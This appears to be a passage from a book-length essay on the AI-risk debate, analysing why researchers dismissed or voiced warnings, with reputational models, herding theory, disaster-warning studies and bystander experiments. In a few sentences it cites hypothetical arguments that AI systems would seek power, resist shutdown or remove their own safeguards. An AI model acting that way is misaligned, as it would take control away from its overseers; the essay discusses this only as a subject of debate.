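Ng questioned whether early work on AI risk would be useful, which he could do while thinking that AI might eventually be very dangerous. A good reply therefore has to show that early work can help. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to do that in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) by imagining that astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. But those astronomers would know what they had to deflect, and Ng's complaint was that he did not know what he would be working against. Russell's better reply was his own version of the Mars comparison, in which he likened AI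 research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Nobody was shipping billions of people to Mars, but people were already spending heavily to build more capable machines.

Ng set serious work apart from speculation with the phrase "those of us shipping AI technology". His interviewer sharpened the contrast by describing Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", though he also mentioned that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board when Google bought his company. Ng's Mars comparison lost most of its reasoning as it spread. In a later answer on Quora, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he kept Mars but left out the dying colonists, and said that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". By March 2017, in a talk reported by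 the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he argued that such hype served to cover up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

### An award, a report and a talk

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also worried about resources. In January 2016 it gave its annual "Luddite" award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, to the "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. ITIF (2016) announced that they had won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees. It argued that panic would discourage investment in AI and deprive society of the benefits. That is a legitimate concern about the effects of alarm, but it doesn't address how likely the catastrophe is.

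ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, more or less admitted that the name of its Luddite Award was meant as a signal, not a literal description. To the rhetorical question of whether Musk and Hawking were Luddites, he answered, "No, of course not", and he found it hard to think of anyone who invested more in AI than Musk. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the Association for Computing Machinery's ACM Ubiquity blog, called the whole exercise "dumb".

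Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence carried much more weight. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) explain that the study's first report, published in September 2016, covered eight areas of city life that AI was already starting to affect. Superintelligence hardly belonged in such a report, but its seventeen authors chose to address it. In that report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) assured readers that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

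Forecasting in 2016 that a "race of superhuman robots" was "not on the horizon" was ordinary, but calling it "probably not even possible" was a far bolder claim. Russell complained that the report gave no argument or evidence for it, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He went a little too far in reading the sentence as a denial that even human-level AI was possible, since the phrase describes something more specific. But he was right that a comparison with the movies is no substitute for a reason. The report was also not independent of the 2009 panel, because Etzioni and Sarit Kraus served on both panels and Barbara Grosz, another 2009 member, chaired the committee that oversaw the Stanford study.

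In October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". In the published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he distinguishes more openly than any of the others between the "inside" view of a strange idea, which engages with its arguments, and the "outside" view, which looks at the people who hold it.

His inside arguments vary in strength. He argued that being smarter doesn't guarantee getting your way, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. This is true, but humans have wiped out plenty of other species. He had a stronger argument about how AI worked in 2016. Its successes came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, which left no obvious part for a machine to keep rewriting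 until it became a genius. He also argued that people who cannot even build a secure webcam could hardly expect to give a self-improving machine reliable values. That argument helps the other side, and many of the people he was mocking would have agreed with it.

To illustrate the outside view, Cegłowski imagined visitors in funny robes who give an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. He thought you would still be right to suspect a cult. AI risk gave him the same feeling, with its godlike being, promise of immortality, urgency and requests for money. Judging an argument by its believers is sensible for people who are easily persuaded, as Cegłowski said he was, and who have no other way to judge it. But the result depends on which believers one looks at, since they included Russell, who had cowritten the standard AI textbook and did not resemble a cultist.

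Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. That was a fair criticism of much of the writing on superintelligence in 2016. Yet physics departments employ string theorists, so an untestable subject can still count as serious work if the right people do it. Cegłowski worked outside AI, as Musk and Hawking did, but Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still presenting his talk to readers nearly ten years later.

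### Why Krueger and Russell blamed the culture

Before 2012, Krueger already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons for their lack of concern were "cultural and historical". When outsiders raised the subject again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their fears as science fiction. In his experience, the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

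His account is valuable because he changed his mind while working in the field, and because it matches what others saw. McAllester had complained that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and "prudent" to consider safety in the meantime. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, prefaced his own belief in rapid progress with a half-joking worry about his place in "the proper scientific circles". But all three men disagreed with the colleagues they described, and none measured how common the attitude was.

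Russell was harsher in a passage, quoted by Yampolskiy, about the objections technical audiences raise when they first hear about AI risk. Some people deny that the problem can be real, arguing for example that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others deflect, accepting the problem but saying that nobody should work on it because it is insoluble, less important than something else, or better left unmentioned. He suspected that the cause was "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against anything that looked like an attack. He found it odd that anyone would defend AI by saying it would never succeed, though this seems less odd in a field that had twice lost its funding after promising too much.

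Russell heard some of these arguments at conferences and doesn't say who made them, so it is hard to know how representative they were. Calling them "denial" also draws a boundary, because it presents an objection as a symptom, and a listener who accepts that diagnosis has less reason to consider the objection. Yampolskiy drew another boundary when he described most AI researchers as the wrong experts, arguing that someone who knows all about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. His point about expertise is reasonable, but it leaves the verdict on AI risk to people who were mostly worried already.

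### What outsiders got wrong

Skeptics can reply that many outsiders really did misunderstand AI, and that correcting them served the public. People often feared that a computer would become conscious and turn on its makers, and nothing in the AI of 2015 suggested that this would happen. The technologist Ramez Naam collected researchers' corrections that May in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*. Etzioni explained that intelligence is different from autonomy. Littman called it unrealistic to expect computers to suddenly wake up, but he took seriously the danger that automated systems would crash the economy or black out a power grid. Hype had also damaged the field, and people who had seen earlier promises end in lost jobs and abandoned projects had good reason to object when others repeated those promises as prophecies.

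This explains much of the irritation, but the corrections were still inadequate because they addressed the fear as films portray it. Bostrom and Russell were worried about a capable machine with the wrong objective, whether or not it was conscious. LeCun came closer to the real disagreement when, in a remark Naam quotes, he took up the question of what would stop a superintelligent system from removing its own safeguards. He observed that most of the people who asked this were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. That may well have been true, but the question was a good one regardless of who asked it.

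### Who was on which side

Naam had introduced his researchers by noting that, as far as he knew, Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had never worked substantially on AI. Alexander answered the same month with his list. He included only AI researchers who were full professors at good universities or respected scientists in industry, and who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a singularity in the near future. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, McAllester and Davison, as well as Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who cowrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. He added Good and Alan Turing, who had expected machines to take control eventually.

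Alexander's list disproves the claim that nobody who really understood AI was worried. It can't show how common worry was, because Alexander went looking for people who held the view. Measuring that takes a survey, such as the one Etzioni published in 2016. Alexander's criteria were also loose, since a person could qualify by expecting a singularity without fearing it. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, for example, expected machines to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as our heirs. A list limited to people who feared catastrophe would have been shorter, but it would still have included Russell, McAllester and Legg.

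The skeptics, too, included both AI insiders (Ng, Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni) and outsiders (Cegłowski and Atkinson). Naam admitted that he was not an AI researcher, though he had managed some. Skeptics were not required to have expertise in AI to take part in the debate.

Alexander thought the boundary had also moved. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, he recalled, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, people asked for real experts in the field. He was summarizing the earlier reaction sarcastically and from memory, but he had quotations for the later one, including some from the interview with Ng. Anyone who looked could already have found Turing, Good and McAllester, though it wasn't unreasonable to ask for experts after hearing from celebrities.

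Alexander doubted that researchers were split into believers and skeptics. The skeptics he read kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both and said the leaders of the worried side did too. The remaining dispute was over whether to start safety research early, and the 2009 panel had already cautiously endorsed some of it. In March 2025 AAAI published another report on the future of the field. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the first of the video discussions that followed was about AGI, and the panelists included Horvitz and Russell.

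## What a false alarm costs the person who raises it

A precaution can be worthwhile for society even when the harm is unlikely, but someone has to propose it, and that person may have private reasons to keep quiet. An AI researcher who says publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe risks some of their reputation. People may remember the researcher as an alarmist if the catastrophe never happens, and may credit them with foresight if it does happen and people survive it.

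A simple model shows how this can discourage warnings that society would want. Let p be the probability of the harm, G the standing a warner gains if it happens, and R the standing the warner loses if it doesn't. On average, warning brings

pG − (1 − p)R,

so it pays privately only if pG > (1 − p)R. Suppose p is 5 percent, G is 50 and R is 10. A 5 percent chance of gaining 50 is worth 2.5, and a 95 percent chance of losing 10 costs 9.5, so the expected result is −7. The warner does better by saying nothing, even though being right would bring five times as much as being wrong would take away.

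This means a person expects to gain from warning only when p is greater than R / (G + R), which here is 10/60, or about 17 percent. In the earlier example of a precaution that cost 1 unit and averted a tenth of a loss of 1,000, society should act once p passes 1 percent. Between those two figures, society would benefit from a warning that nobody has a selfish reason to give. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, which lies in that range. The values of G and R are invented, though, and a smaller R or a larger G would narrow the gap.

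Someone who warns of extinction has much less to gain personally than someone who warns of a lesser danger. If extinction happens, nobody will be around to admire them, so warning helps their reputation on balance only if the danger is close to 100 percent likely. Someone who dismisses the danger risks little, because they will look right if the world survives and nobody will be left to blame them if it doesn't.

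Finance has a milder version of the same problem, because investors who survive a crash can at least fire the fund manager. *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015) models star funds that use their status to charge investors more while exposing them to rare but very large losses. Similarly, someone who sells insurance against disasters collects premiums and looks clever every year until a disaster happens.

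The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Many people who warn about extinction want to prevent it, and they may be willing to lose some standing to do so. If a warning has no date, nobody can call it a false alarm in any particular year. That protects the warner from R, but critics can complain that nothing could ever prove the warning wrong. Forecasts with dates can be checked, and some about AI have already failed. Some of the reward for a warning also comes immediately, as attention or donations, before anyone knows whether it was right.

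### Why a good warner can look like a crank

Suppose a researcher warns of ten unrelated dangers, gives each a 5 percent chance, and is exactly right about the odds. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. So even with perfect estimates, the researcher will more likely than not have issued ten warnings and seen no disasters.

How much should this record count against the forecaster? Imagine an observer who began at even odds between two possibilities. Either the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that things she calls 5 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time, or she is a crank who warns of nothing real. Ten quiet outcomes were certain if she is a crank and 60 percent likely if she is calibrated. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is calibrated is now

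(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.37.

Ten warnings that appear to have failed should lower the observer's confidence only modestly, from 50 percent to about 37 percent. It would take 58 such warnings in a row without a disaster to lower it below 5 percent.

Audiences can reasonably be harsher than this. The calculation works only because the forecaster said "5 percent". Someone who says ten times that disaster is coming, and sees none, has made ten mistakes. An observer who has met a lot of cranks may also start well below even odds. But people sometimes count one quiet outcome many times. Ten researchers who warned about superintelligence in 2015 were warning of one danger, so if it never arrives, that counts as one false alarm.

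PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for disaster planners, likewise argues that a properly constructed warning does not become false just because the danger passes. But it accepts that officials are right to worry about people ignoring warnings. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, the National Weather Service asked residents who thought the storm "over-hyped and exaggerated" to err on the side of caution.

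### The rock and the volcano

An audience that promotes whoever has the best record may gradually get rid of everyone who gives warnings. Alexander makes this argument with a fable in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. The queen of a volcanic island founds a society of experts to tell her when the volcano will erupt. The chance of an eruption in any year is one in a thousand, and the signs are faint. Some of the experts study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock with "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" written on it. Whenever the volcano stays quiet, the queen punishes the expert who raised the alarm, grumbles at those who weren't sure, and promotes the followers of the rock. After five hundred years they are her only advisers, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

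The queen's mistake is easy to make. If the volcano has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year, an adviser with a forty-year career has a 96 percent chance of never seeing an eruption. There is a 61 percent chance of no eruption even in five hundred years. Nearly all the followers of the rock would retire with perfect records, and nobody could tell from those records that they had never looked at the volcano.

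Alexander also worried about false confidence. Someone who already thinks a disaster is 99.9 percent unlikely might become 99.999 percent sure after several experts agree. But if the experts were only using the same rule of thumb, their agreement added no evidence. His list of rules that are almost always right includes "This potential threat won't destroy the world." The essay is not evidence that skeptics about AI were using the rock. Brooks and Ng had reasons specific to AI, such as how little a robot vacuum cleaner understands. The fable fits better where an expert offered reassurance without examining the argument.

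The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that the queen had caused the problem. She asked for warnings but rewarded reassurance, so her advisers learned that their job was to *tell her* the volcano was not erupting. Unlike Alexander's explanation, this one doesn't require anybody to believe the rock, since an adviser who suspects an eruption will still keep quiet if speaking up only brings trouble. Mowshowitz suggested that a queen who really wanted warnings should let others judge whether each alarm was justified, reward the justified ones, and become suspicious if too many years passed without any. He also suggested that she occasionally dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano to see who reported it.

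Mowshowitz doubted that many rules of thumb are right 99.9 percent of the time. One of Alexander's characters debunks strange ideas for a living and condemned one possible covid drug too quickly. Mowshowitz calculated that a 99.9 percent record would allow her one such mistake per thousand columns, or about one every ten years at two columns a week. A futurist who always bets that nothing will change would also do badly once people kept score, since things do change.

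Mowshowitz's best objection is that some warnings are worse than none. Alexander tells a second fable, about a port whose favorite weatherman never predicts a hurricane. Mowshowitz supposes that hurricanes follow only 2 percent of rival forecasters' warnings, while every warning keeps ships in port. In that case, the town is right to ignore the rivals. He makes a similar estimate for a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. She would see 160,000 people in forty years and miss perhaps three cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented, but she would also spare many people needless tests and treatment.

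Mowshowitz added that the calculation is very different if the "hurricane" is an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. That is true, but a larger loss doesn't make a warning more informative. The shaman he imagined, who predicts hurricanes by throwing bones, would be no more useful if hurricanes were ten times as deadly. People who warn about AI risk need some reason to think their worry rises with the danger.

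A reader of the essay who had worked as a lifeguard offered a comparison. He estimated that somebody was drowning in about one of every 100,000 glances he took at the pool, so being right 99.9 percent of the time would have been a terrible record. Lifeguards keep looking because a glance takes almost no effort and everyone notices if they miss a drowning. With AI risk, the precautions may be expensive, and a miss might leave nobody to notice it.

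### Following the first expert

An expert's standing also depends on what other experts have already said. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers may ignore what they know privately and copy one another's decisions to protect their reputations in the job market. This can be rational for the managers even though it is bad for investors.

The model has two managers, who decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb and doesn't know which. Smart managers get useful information about whether the investment will succeed, while dumb managers get noise that looks the same. The second manager sees what the first one did. Employers then judge both managers by their choices and by how the investment turned out.

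Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to receive the same information and so make the same mistakes. In *Reputational Herding* (2011), lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda wrote that smart agents "observe a piece of the same truth". This encourages copying. Suppose half of all managers are smart, all smart managers get the same signal, and dumb ones in effect flip a coin. Before anyone knows how the investment turns out, employers who learned that two managers' signals agreed would put the chance that the second manager is smart at 60 percent. If the signals disagreed, at least one manager would have to be dumb, and the figure would fall to 33 percent. So a second manager with a different signal has good reason to hide it. Even if employers realize that everyone copies and learn nothing from it, their estimate stays at 50 percent instead of falling to 33.

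Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying doesn't generally require shared information. Managers want to look well informed, so they choose whatever is most likely to prove right. Suppose an investment looks promising from the start. The first manager receives a good signal and invests, and the second then receives a bad signal. If the signals are equally reliable, they cancel out and leave the original odds, which favored investing. The second manager therefore invests too, and the bad signal never becomes public.

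This version fits AI risk fairly well. Suppose most researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely, and the first prominent one to comment says so. A second researcher has seen something troubling and now puts the chance at 10 percent instead of 2. No catastrophe is still by far the most likely outcome, so predicting it is the safest choice for anyone who wants to be proved right. The public hears two experts agree and never learns about the 10 percent. The researcher could publish the number, but that helps only if people judge forecasts by more than whether they landed on the right side of 50 percent.

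Copying can also spread alarm. Once enough respected colleagues have called a danger serious, a researcher who doubts it may seem to have missed what smart people saw. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish such reputational herding from statistical herding, in which people follow others because the others' choices are evidence. A researcher who thinks "my colleagues know this field and they aren't worried" may be reasoning sensibly. An outsider who sees a united profession can't easily tell which kind of herding produced the agreement.

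### Tornadoes and icy roads

Weather services issue so many warnings that researchers can measure the effects of false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates, controlling for factors such as tornado strength. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, they expected 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They estimated that a fall in the national rate over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

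Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe anyone's decisions, so they could not confirm the obvious explanation for those large effects, which is that people who had heard too many false alarms stopped taking shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that their statistics missed.

An experiment can get around that problem. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students manage a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and leaving them unsalted on a night that froze cost $5,000. At those prices salting pays, on average, when the chance of freezing is above 20 percent. A computerized aid advised the students, and LeClerc varied how high the chance had to be before it recommended salt. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. He analyzed the results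 of 354 students, and averaged their trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Aid advised salt when the chance reached | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20 percent | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30 percent | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40 percent | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

The best policy, which was to advise salt at 20 percent, produced false alarms on 29 of 45 nights, so an adviser can be wrong about two thirds of the time and still be giving the right advice. Students said they trusted the aid that missed 11 of 18 freezes at least as much as the ideal one, though the difference is too small to mean much. But their decisions matched its advice no more often than those of students who had received no advice. Missing most of the freezes reduced the aid's influence without lowering the trust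 students reported.

LeClerc and Joslyn concluded from the experiment, published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but that reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing worked better, raising their average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and cutting the expected cost of their decisions from $1,052 to $1,002 a night. This supports the idea that people who give warnings should state the odds, as the calibrated forecaster did. But nobody can calculate a reliable probability of extinction the way meteorologists can for frost.

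Later research on tornadoes found much less evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, combined four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with records of warnings in their counties. On average, about 87 percent of local warnings had been false alarms, but respondents guessed 39 percent, and their guesses were unrelated to the true local rate. The true rate did not predict whether people reported taking protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report it. After a false alarm, respondents mostly felt relieved and grateful, and no angrier than they had felt during the warning.

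Some surveys found otherwise. In one by Trainor and colleagues (2015), cited by Lim and colleagues, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. In another, by Ripberger and colleagues (2015), both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the Weather Service, so forecasters can't keep the public's trust simply by not issuing warnings. All these surveys depend on what people remember or intend. There are also clear cases of people giving up on an alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes one in the town of Carnation, where the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and waited, but no residents came.

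Weather forecasters probably lose some influence through false alarms, but usually not much. AI researchers might lose more. Giving warnings is the Weather Service's job, and it keeps that job after a false alarm. Nobody asked most AI researchers to warn the public, and their careers depend on other things. The weather studies also measure whether people act on a warning, not what they think of the person who gave it.

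### How often the alarm was false

If warnings about new technologies nearly always turned out to be wrong, audiences would have good reason to distrust the people who give them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for cases in which a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. They collected 88 alleged examples and accepted only four: saccharin, food irradiation, Southern leaf corn blight, and the American response to swine flu. In the rest, they judged that the risk was real or still uncertain, that no government had regulated, or that the case was about trading one risk for another.

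The review's figure of four out of 88 doesn't show how often warnings are false, because the review started from a list of accusations rather than from all warnings. It also excluded alarms that no government acted on, though mistaken ones can still embarrass the people who raised them. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review used questionable criteria to classify very uncertain risks as real.

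The swine flu case shows how much a false alarm can hurt the person who raises it. In 1976, after an outbreak at an army base, David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to rare cases of paralysis. Sencer lost his job early the next year. The program he backed had hurt some people, so his case is also a reminder that audiences sometimes punish a person for the precaution they recommended rather than for their prediction.

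The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects including fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT and birth control pills, and judged them with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He looked for signs that were visible from the start, such as where the alarm came from, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it, and found some that helped separate true warnings from false ones. People who could use such signs would not have to wait for a disaster before deciding whom to trust. But the same signs may not work for warnings about AI, which are too recent to be judged with that much hindsight.

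### When the precaution works

A successful precaution can look like a false alarm. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so programmers expected them to confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion to fix the problem in the United States alone, by a government estimate. New Year's Day 2000 passed with few serious failures, and many people decided that the whole thing had been a hoax or a panic.

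Whether the Y2K warning was a false alarm depends on what unrepaired computers would have done, since a false alarm warns of harm that would not have occurred even without the warning. Some unrepaired computers certainly failed. One at a hospital in northern England mishandled dates and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. Skeptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and also had few serious problems. But those countries depended less on computers than the United States did, and they could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Most likely, the danger was real and some of the spending was unnecessary.

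To include this in the private model, let a be the chance that a warning leads people to prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened. The harm then occurs with probability p × (1 − a), and in every other case the audience sees nothing. With the earlier numbers and a at 50 percent, the chance that the warner is visibly proved right falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the expected result of warning falls from −7 to −8.5. If the warning were certain to work, the result would be −10. A warning that is more likely to prevent harm is therefore worse for the warner's standing, unless people can trace the prevention to the warning.

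Programmers could show that the year-2000 bug was real by pointing to the faulty lines of code, or by setting a computer's clock forward and watching it fail. If safety research one day prevents an AI catastrophe, the researchers will need similar evidence. Without it, the skeptics will appear to have been right all along, and anyone whose prediction was wrong could also claim to have prevented a disaster.

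### Climate scientists and an earthquake

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared projections with what happened and found that assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had underestimated at least some important features of global warming, including sea level rise. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint, objectivity and skepticism, which makes a less dramatic claim feel more scientific. If they are right, scientists may play down a danger simply because they are trying to do good science, without considering their careers.

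Their evidence is suggestive, but other projections, including those for average temperature, were more accurate, and it is hard to prove why a group of scientists chose a low estimate. An error in the other direction does show what the IPCC had to fear. Its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. When the mistake became public in early 2010, it made headlines around the world and helped prompt an outside review of the IPCC's procedures. Underestimating sea level rise caused no comparable scandal.

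Reassurance can also have serious consequences, as it did in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for months when, on 31 March 2009, a group of experts met there to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favorable sign because they released energy. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the reassurance persuaded people to stay indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years.

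So the dismisser in the model does not always go unpunished. But before the L'Aquila earthquake, the authorities had also reported Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, to the police for causing alarm, because he had been predicting a large earthquake from radon measurements. Seismologists did not think his method worked, and an earlier warning, for a town some distance away, had proved false. Within a few years, Italian officials had pursued one man for raising an alarm and seven for failing to raise one. The second case was possible because there were survivors to bring it, so a serious AI accident that left most people alive might lead to similar trials, but extinction would not.

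### Whether bad news makes the speaker look clever

The gains from a warning discussed so far depend on its coming true, but people may admire a pessimist immediately. "Brilliant but Cruel", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, opens with the remark that "Only pessimism sounds profound." Amabile took two book reviews by the same critic from *The New York Times*, removed the critic's name, and altered the wording to make favorable and unfavorable versions. She showed excerpts to 55 students (The Dish, 2014). They rated the negative reviewer as more intelligent and competent (Justin Berg's chapter in *Creativity at Work*, edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020) but less likeable (abstract reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*).

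Amabile's students were rating someone who criticized another person's work. In the argument about AI risk, that describes a skeptic who ridicules a warning at least as well as it describes the person who gave it. Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars, for example, was harsh criticism of someone else's idea. The students' ratings therefore don't clearly count against the idea that skeptics gained standing by sounding calm, even though the person predicting disaster is the gloomy one. Sounding clever also doesn't mean being right. In Berg's research on circuses, managers judged new acts more harshly than the people who created acts did, and were worse at predicting which ones audiences would like.

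Pascal Boyer and Nora Parren tested something closer to a warning in *Threat-related information suggests competence* (2015). In five studies, they asked participants to compare two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a danger, and say which was more knowledgeable. Participants tended to choose the one that mentioned the danger. Boyer and Parren suggest that this may help rumors spread, because listeners take people who talk about hazards more seriously. All the participants were North American, and they judged the sources before anyone could know whether the danger was real.

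If A is the standing a warner gains from that immediate credit, warning is worthwhile when A + pG is greater than (1 − p)R. In the first example, any A above 7 would be enough. Someone who cares mostly about today's audience might then warn too often, and someone who expects to work in the same field for thirty years might warn too rarely. This could partly explain why Musk and Hawking spoke more freely about AI than most computer scientists did, although both also had enough standing to lose some without much harm.

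None of these experiments was about AI. A direct test would describe the same AI researcher to several groups of people, varying only whether the researcher warns of a catastrophe, dismisses the danger or doesn't mention it, and ask each group to rate the researcher's competence. The experimenters could then tell everyone that ten years had passed without a catastrophe and ask for new ratings. No well-known study has done this, so any values of A, G and R for people who warn about AI are guesses.

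## Why worried researchers may stay silent in front of colleagues

A researcher worried about AI may look at how colleagues are behaving before speaking up. If they all seem calm, the worry may be mistaken, but they may also be hiding the same worry.

### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes the classic experiment on calm in groups. Students invited to an interview filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke began to pour through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched to see whether anyone would report it, and ended the test after six minutes, when the room was thick with smoke.

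Some students sat alone, and 75 percent of them reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it, and only 10 percent reported it. The remaining students sat in groups of three strangers, none of them actors. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. If each stranger had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, all three would have stayed silent only about 2 percent of the time (0.25³), and about 98 percent of groups would have reported it. Only one of the 24 people in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before it became unpleasant.

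Psychologists often explain the result as pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others do not. Each stranger was uneasy about the smoke but tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw that the other two looked calm. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) gives a more familiar example. After a difficult lecture nobody asks a question, so each confused student concludes that everyone else understood.

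The smoke experiment only partly fits this explanation. Students who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. If they were sincere, their companions' calm had changed their minds, and they had no fear left to hide. This matters for AI because an anonymous survey can reveal worries that researchers are hiding, but not worries they lost because their colleagues seemed calm.

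Lütz and Wardil simulated how this might happen. Half the people in their model start out privately inclined to speak, and they meet in groups of 20 that begin in silence. One at a time, each person either follows their own inclination or copies the group. Once one person has spoken, the chance that the next copier speaks too is

(1/20)^(1 − γ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the influence of a lone speaker. With γ at 0.5 the chance is 22 percent, and at 0.9 it is 74 percent, so a first speaker with enough influence can bring many others along. But when people copied one another too often, hardly anyone spoke first, and those who had wanted to speak gradually stopped wanting to. The group ended up sincerely silent. That result depends on an assumption that people sometimes come to believe what they repeatedly do, and the simulation contains no data about AI researchers.

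### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment in 2017 to explain why so few people were acting on the risk from AGI. He pointed out that people leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. If doubt about the fire made people hesitate over smoke, they should hesitate even more over an alarm. He concluded that they are mainly afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that everyone else hears it, and so on, so people can leave without losing face.

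Yudkowsky thought nothing would ever make it socially safe to voice worry about AGI, partly because even the people building a technology can fail to foresee it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky's point was that "fifty years away" feels the same to the person saying it whether it is true or badly wrong, though we can't infer from two famous cases how often experts are surprised.

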